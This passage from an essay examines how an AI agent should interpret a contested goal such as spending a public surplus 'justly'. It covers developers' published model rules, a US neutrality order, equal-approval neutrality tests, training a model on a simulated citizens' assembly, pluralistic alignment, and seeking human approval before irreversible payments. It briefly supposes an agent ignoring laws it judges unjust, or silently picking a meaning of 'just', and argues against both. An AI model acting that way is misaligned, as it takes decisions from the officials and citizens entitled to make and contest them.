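The law can override both the official and her government. If a statute requires the region to return surpluses to taxpayers, the agent doesn't have to choose a meaning, and a household that thinks the agent misapplied the statute can go to court. But statutes also contain contested words, and a duty to spend "equitably" would leave the agent with another undefined term. The law usually determines who may interpret those words, however.

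A lawful distribution may still be unjust. That gives citizens a reason to change the law, but it is only a weak reason for an agent to ignore the law. If an agent ignored laws it considered unjust, people with other conceptions of justice could never rely on it to follow rules they had won by voting. OpenAI's rules forbid its models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality.

### What developers publish

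Many goals will leave words like "justice" or "freedom" undefined, and an agent's behaviour will then depend heavily on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends written rules by arguing that greater intelligence can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI adds that ambiguity causes more problems as models act more independently. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and argue against the policy.

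The October 2025 version of the Spec gives an agent little help with "justly". On moral questions, OpenAI wants its models to set out laws, norms and differing views "without taking a stance", except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. The Spec's example answer on taxing the wealthy gives arguments about public services and fairness, then about investment and growth, but doesn't define a just distribution.

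Fairness is covered in more detail. When helping with decisions, a model should not prefer people because of protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". In the example, identical proofs from Mike and Maria must get the same mark. This is close to defining fairness as identical treatment, but someone could argue that the context requires recruiting harder from an under-represented group.

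Freedom appears mostly as users' control over the tool and as the freedom to hold, hear and discuss ideas. Neither sense would help an agent decide whether to end a master's legal power over his servant or pay for a traveller's car repair.

The Spec also has a fallback for unclear requests, which is to assume the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person. That works for booking a hotel but not for deciding how to use the surplus, because reasonable people disagree about whether the refund is the best plan or the worst. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the treatment of political questions.

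In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic likewise asks its Claude models to be even-handed on political topics and generally to keep their political opinions to themselves. The constitution lists the concepts of justice, fairness and equality among the values to weigh but does not choose between rival accounts of them, which Dworkin calls conceptions. Anthropic explains that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense.

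If a developer wrote a conception of justice into its rules, a company that nobody elected would be choosing for users in many countries. OpenAI partly accepts this objection. It writes that training models to follow its own view of what is good for society would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale. It therefore relies mainly on defaults that users and application builders can override, and it revises its rules after public feedback, although its own staff approve the final wording. This answer is persuasive for users who notice a default and change it, but it has little force for an official who never realised that "justly" had several meanings.

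Models also follow published rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent and did worse on avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but even if newer models follow the rules better, the rules are still ambiguous, as He and colleagues showed when they found disagreement over a rule about equality.

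### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

Governments can also influence developers as customers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The order requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour dogmas, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance directing agencies to put these principles into contracts and collect documents about the models from vendors.

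Under the ban on building in judgements, neutrality depends mainly on intention. A model could lean strongly to one side and still pass if the lean came from its training text and nobody had planned it. The same model might fail a test of effects, such as a comparison of its answers with each party's views.

The order also takes a side on what fairness means. By calling diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma, it makes an agent that recruits harder from an under-represented group look suspect and one that ignores group membership look neutral. A supporter can reply that an elected government may decide how its own agencies treat people. That is a good argument for letting the law choose a conception of fairness, but it does not make the choice neutral.

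### Equal approval

Stray (2025) looks for a standard that people on opposing sides could accept in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. He argues that a neutral model can sometimes change people's political opinions. A developer could train a model to have no effect on voting, but the model would then have to hide good arguments from people who had reason to change their minds.

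His alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside other views, not whether it is the answer they wanted. The best answer is approved by the same percentage of people on every side, and that percentage is as high as possible. Here are invented results for four answers a model might write to a question about what to do with the surplus.

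| Answer | Approval among supporters of aid | Approval among supporters of the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 70% |

Answer A pleases one side, and C treats the sides equally but satisfies hardly anyone. Stray's definition selects B. Both sides approve of D more than B, but D loses only because its two approval figures differ. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which could favour D, since both sides reach at least 60 per cent. The two descriptions differ in the same way as equality and maximin, and choosing B over D invites the levelling-down objection. Applying the test therefore involves deciding what fairness requires, although the test was meant to avoid taking sides on that question.

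Stray bases the standard on equal respect for the people who disagree, not on the claim that their views are equally good. His hardest problem is deciding who counts as a side. He would include views that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks it may be practical to test only three to five groups. If researchers tested only left and right, they would put utilitarians and followers of maximin in the same group, although the revised surplus case divides them. Someone could also manipulate the result by making a fringe view look popular.

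Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no system can be fully neutral, because people judge neutrality differently and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose ways to approximate it. For example, a model can present several reasonable views or disclose its political leaning, and a market can offer models with different leanings. A varied market would be little help to residents whose government uses only one model.

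### A representative public

A government could instead ask the people who will live with the result. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group hears evidence, discusses a question and makes a recommendation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly.

They took 373 possible outcomes and formed 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes was better. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six American citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from census records, and each citizen voted. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on about four fifths of the questions by minimising this quantity, along with a second term that protected its general language ability:

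loss = −p log q₁ − (1 − p) log q₂

Here p is the share of citizens who preferred the first outcome, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. If four of the six citizens preferred the first outcome, the loss is lowest when the model chooses it with probability two thirds. The model therefore learns how divided the citizens were as well as which side won.

On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its policy preferences also moved away from the cluster that contained most models. This shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, and that the change extends to new questions of the same kind.

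The simulated assembly shows much less about what a public would choose. No real citizens took part, and the simulated ones voted without the discussion that distinguishes an assembly from a poll. Mazeika and colleagues made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, regardless of state or occupation, and included no independents. Their prompt also told the model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones. Those instructions may have corrected for the model's own political lean, but they also meant that the researchers' idea of a typical partisan helped shape the assembly's politics.

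Six votes are also too few to settle close questions. If a population is evenly divided, six people chosen at random will still produce a majority 69 per cent of the time, and chance will decide which side wins. A score of 90.6 per cent therefore suggests that the simulated citizens were seldom evenly divided. Many of the questions may have been easy, or simulated people may disagree too little, as they did in later tests with Korean and American characters.

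The training changed which of two described outcomes the model preferred, but these preferences were only loosely connected to its other choices. When asked open-ended questions, the trained model picked its most valued option in 30.0 per cent of cases, compared with 36.6 per cent before training. An agent using this model might still spend the surplus in a way its assembly would reject.

A real assembly would avoid some of these problems, and its members would have a better claim than a company's staff to decide what their region owes its residents. Their votes might still not produce a conception. Suppose two of six citizens rank growth first, aid second and the refund third. Two others rank aid first, then the refund, then growth, and the last two rank the refund first, then growth, then aid. Growth then beats aid, aid beats the refund, and the refund beats growth, each by four votes to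 two. The assembly would need to discuss the plans further or adopt a rule for breaking the cycle, and different rules could produce different winners.

Majorities can also be unjust to minorities. Supporters of assemblies can answer that an assembly would work within constitutional rights, as a legislature does, and that the alternative is usually a decision by fewer people with less scrutiny.

### Several meanings in one system

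Some researchers would rather preserve the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does. A follow-up, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), has a main model draw on smaller models that each represent a particular community.

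These approaches suit conversation. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company aims to help users explore several perspectives on political topics instead of offering a single answer. The roughly 500 prompts in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also test how models discuss politics. An official who asks a chatbot what justice requires can read about all four plans, and the only drawback is the time it takes.

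An agent that can make payments can describe four plans, but it can't spend the same dollar on all of them. If it follows whichever perspective it is asked to, someone must choose what to ask for. If it matches the proportions of opinion in a population where 30 per cent favour the refund, it must in effect hold a lottery that gives the refund a 30 per cent chance. That gives each side a chance in proportion to its support, but the losing side may reasonably object that nobody gave a reason for the result.

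Dividing the money is the more natural compromise. If the agent spent half on targeted aid and half on the refund, and the effects were proportional, the three groups would have incomes of 15, 32 and 78.5 thousand dollars. This mixture does not rank first under any of the conceptions applied to the original case. The poor get 5 thousand dollars less than under targeted aid, and taxpayers get back only half of what is theirs under the entitlement view. People might still accept it as a fair settlement. But how much each side should concede is a political judgement, and the agent has no more authority to make it than to choose one of the original plans.

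### Asking before the money moves

An agent can do much of the work before anyone settles the meaning. It can check the accounts, forecast incomes, find out whether the law restricts the surplus, and prepare the payment files for each plan. The conceptions start to require different actions when the agent is about to commit the money, so it needs approval then.

OpenAI already asks for something similar. When a user's values are unclear, its agents should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. They should also agree the limits of a task with the user beforehand, in a way that will "resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values". OpenAI warns against asking too often, because people who must confirm every trivial step learn to approve everything. Asking the user once what "justly" means is therefore more useful than asking 40 questions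 about individual payments.

How much the official's approval means depends on how the agent words that question. "Approve the just allocation?" would not tell her that the agent had chosen between meanings of "just". The agent could instead state which meaning it has adopted, which plan that meaning favours and what the main alternative is, and give the incomes of the poor and the rich under both plans. The official can then see what she is approving, or see that she ought to take it to the council.

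Stating an assumption without waiting for a reply is weaker than waiting for one. It helps only if someone reads the message before the money is spent. Otherwise, the message just explains what happened. The agent could make the payments in stages, so that a correction after the first quarter of the surplus was spent would still leave the rest to spend differently. Money already paid to poor households would be hard to recover, and taking it back could itself be unjust.

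An agent that always waits is also favouring an outcome, because while the money stays in the bank, poor households go without aid and taxpayers without their refund. If nobody has answered by the deadline, OpenAI would have the agent make reasonable assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios. Targeted aid looks like a safe choice by that standard, since it comes first by maximin and by the sum of logarithms, second by equality and third by total income. But three of those four measures favour raising low incomes in some way, and none represents the entitlement view, so whoever lists the plausible conceptions can largely determine which plan looks safe.

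The council could avoid this by naming a fallback when it sets the goal, such as holding the money until its next meeting or paying out a fixed part of it. It could also require the agent to record the meaning it used and who approved it, so that a household that got nothing would know which decision to challenge.
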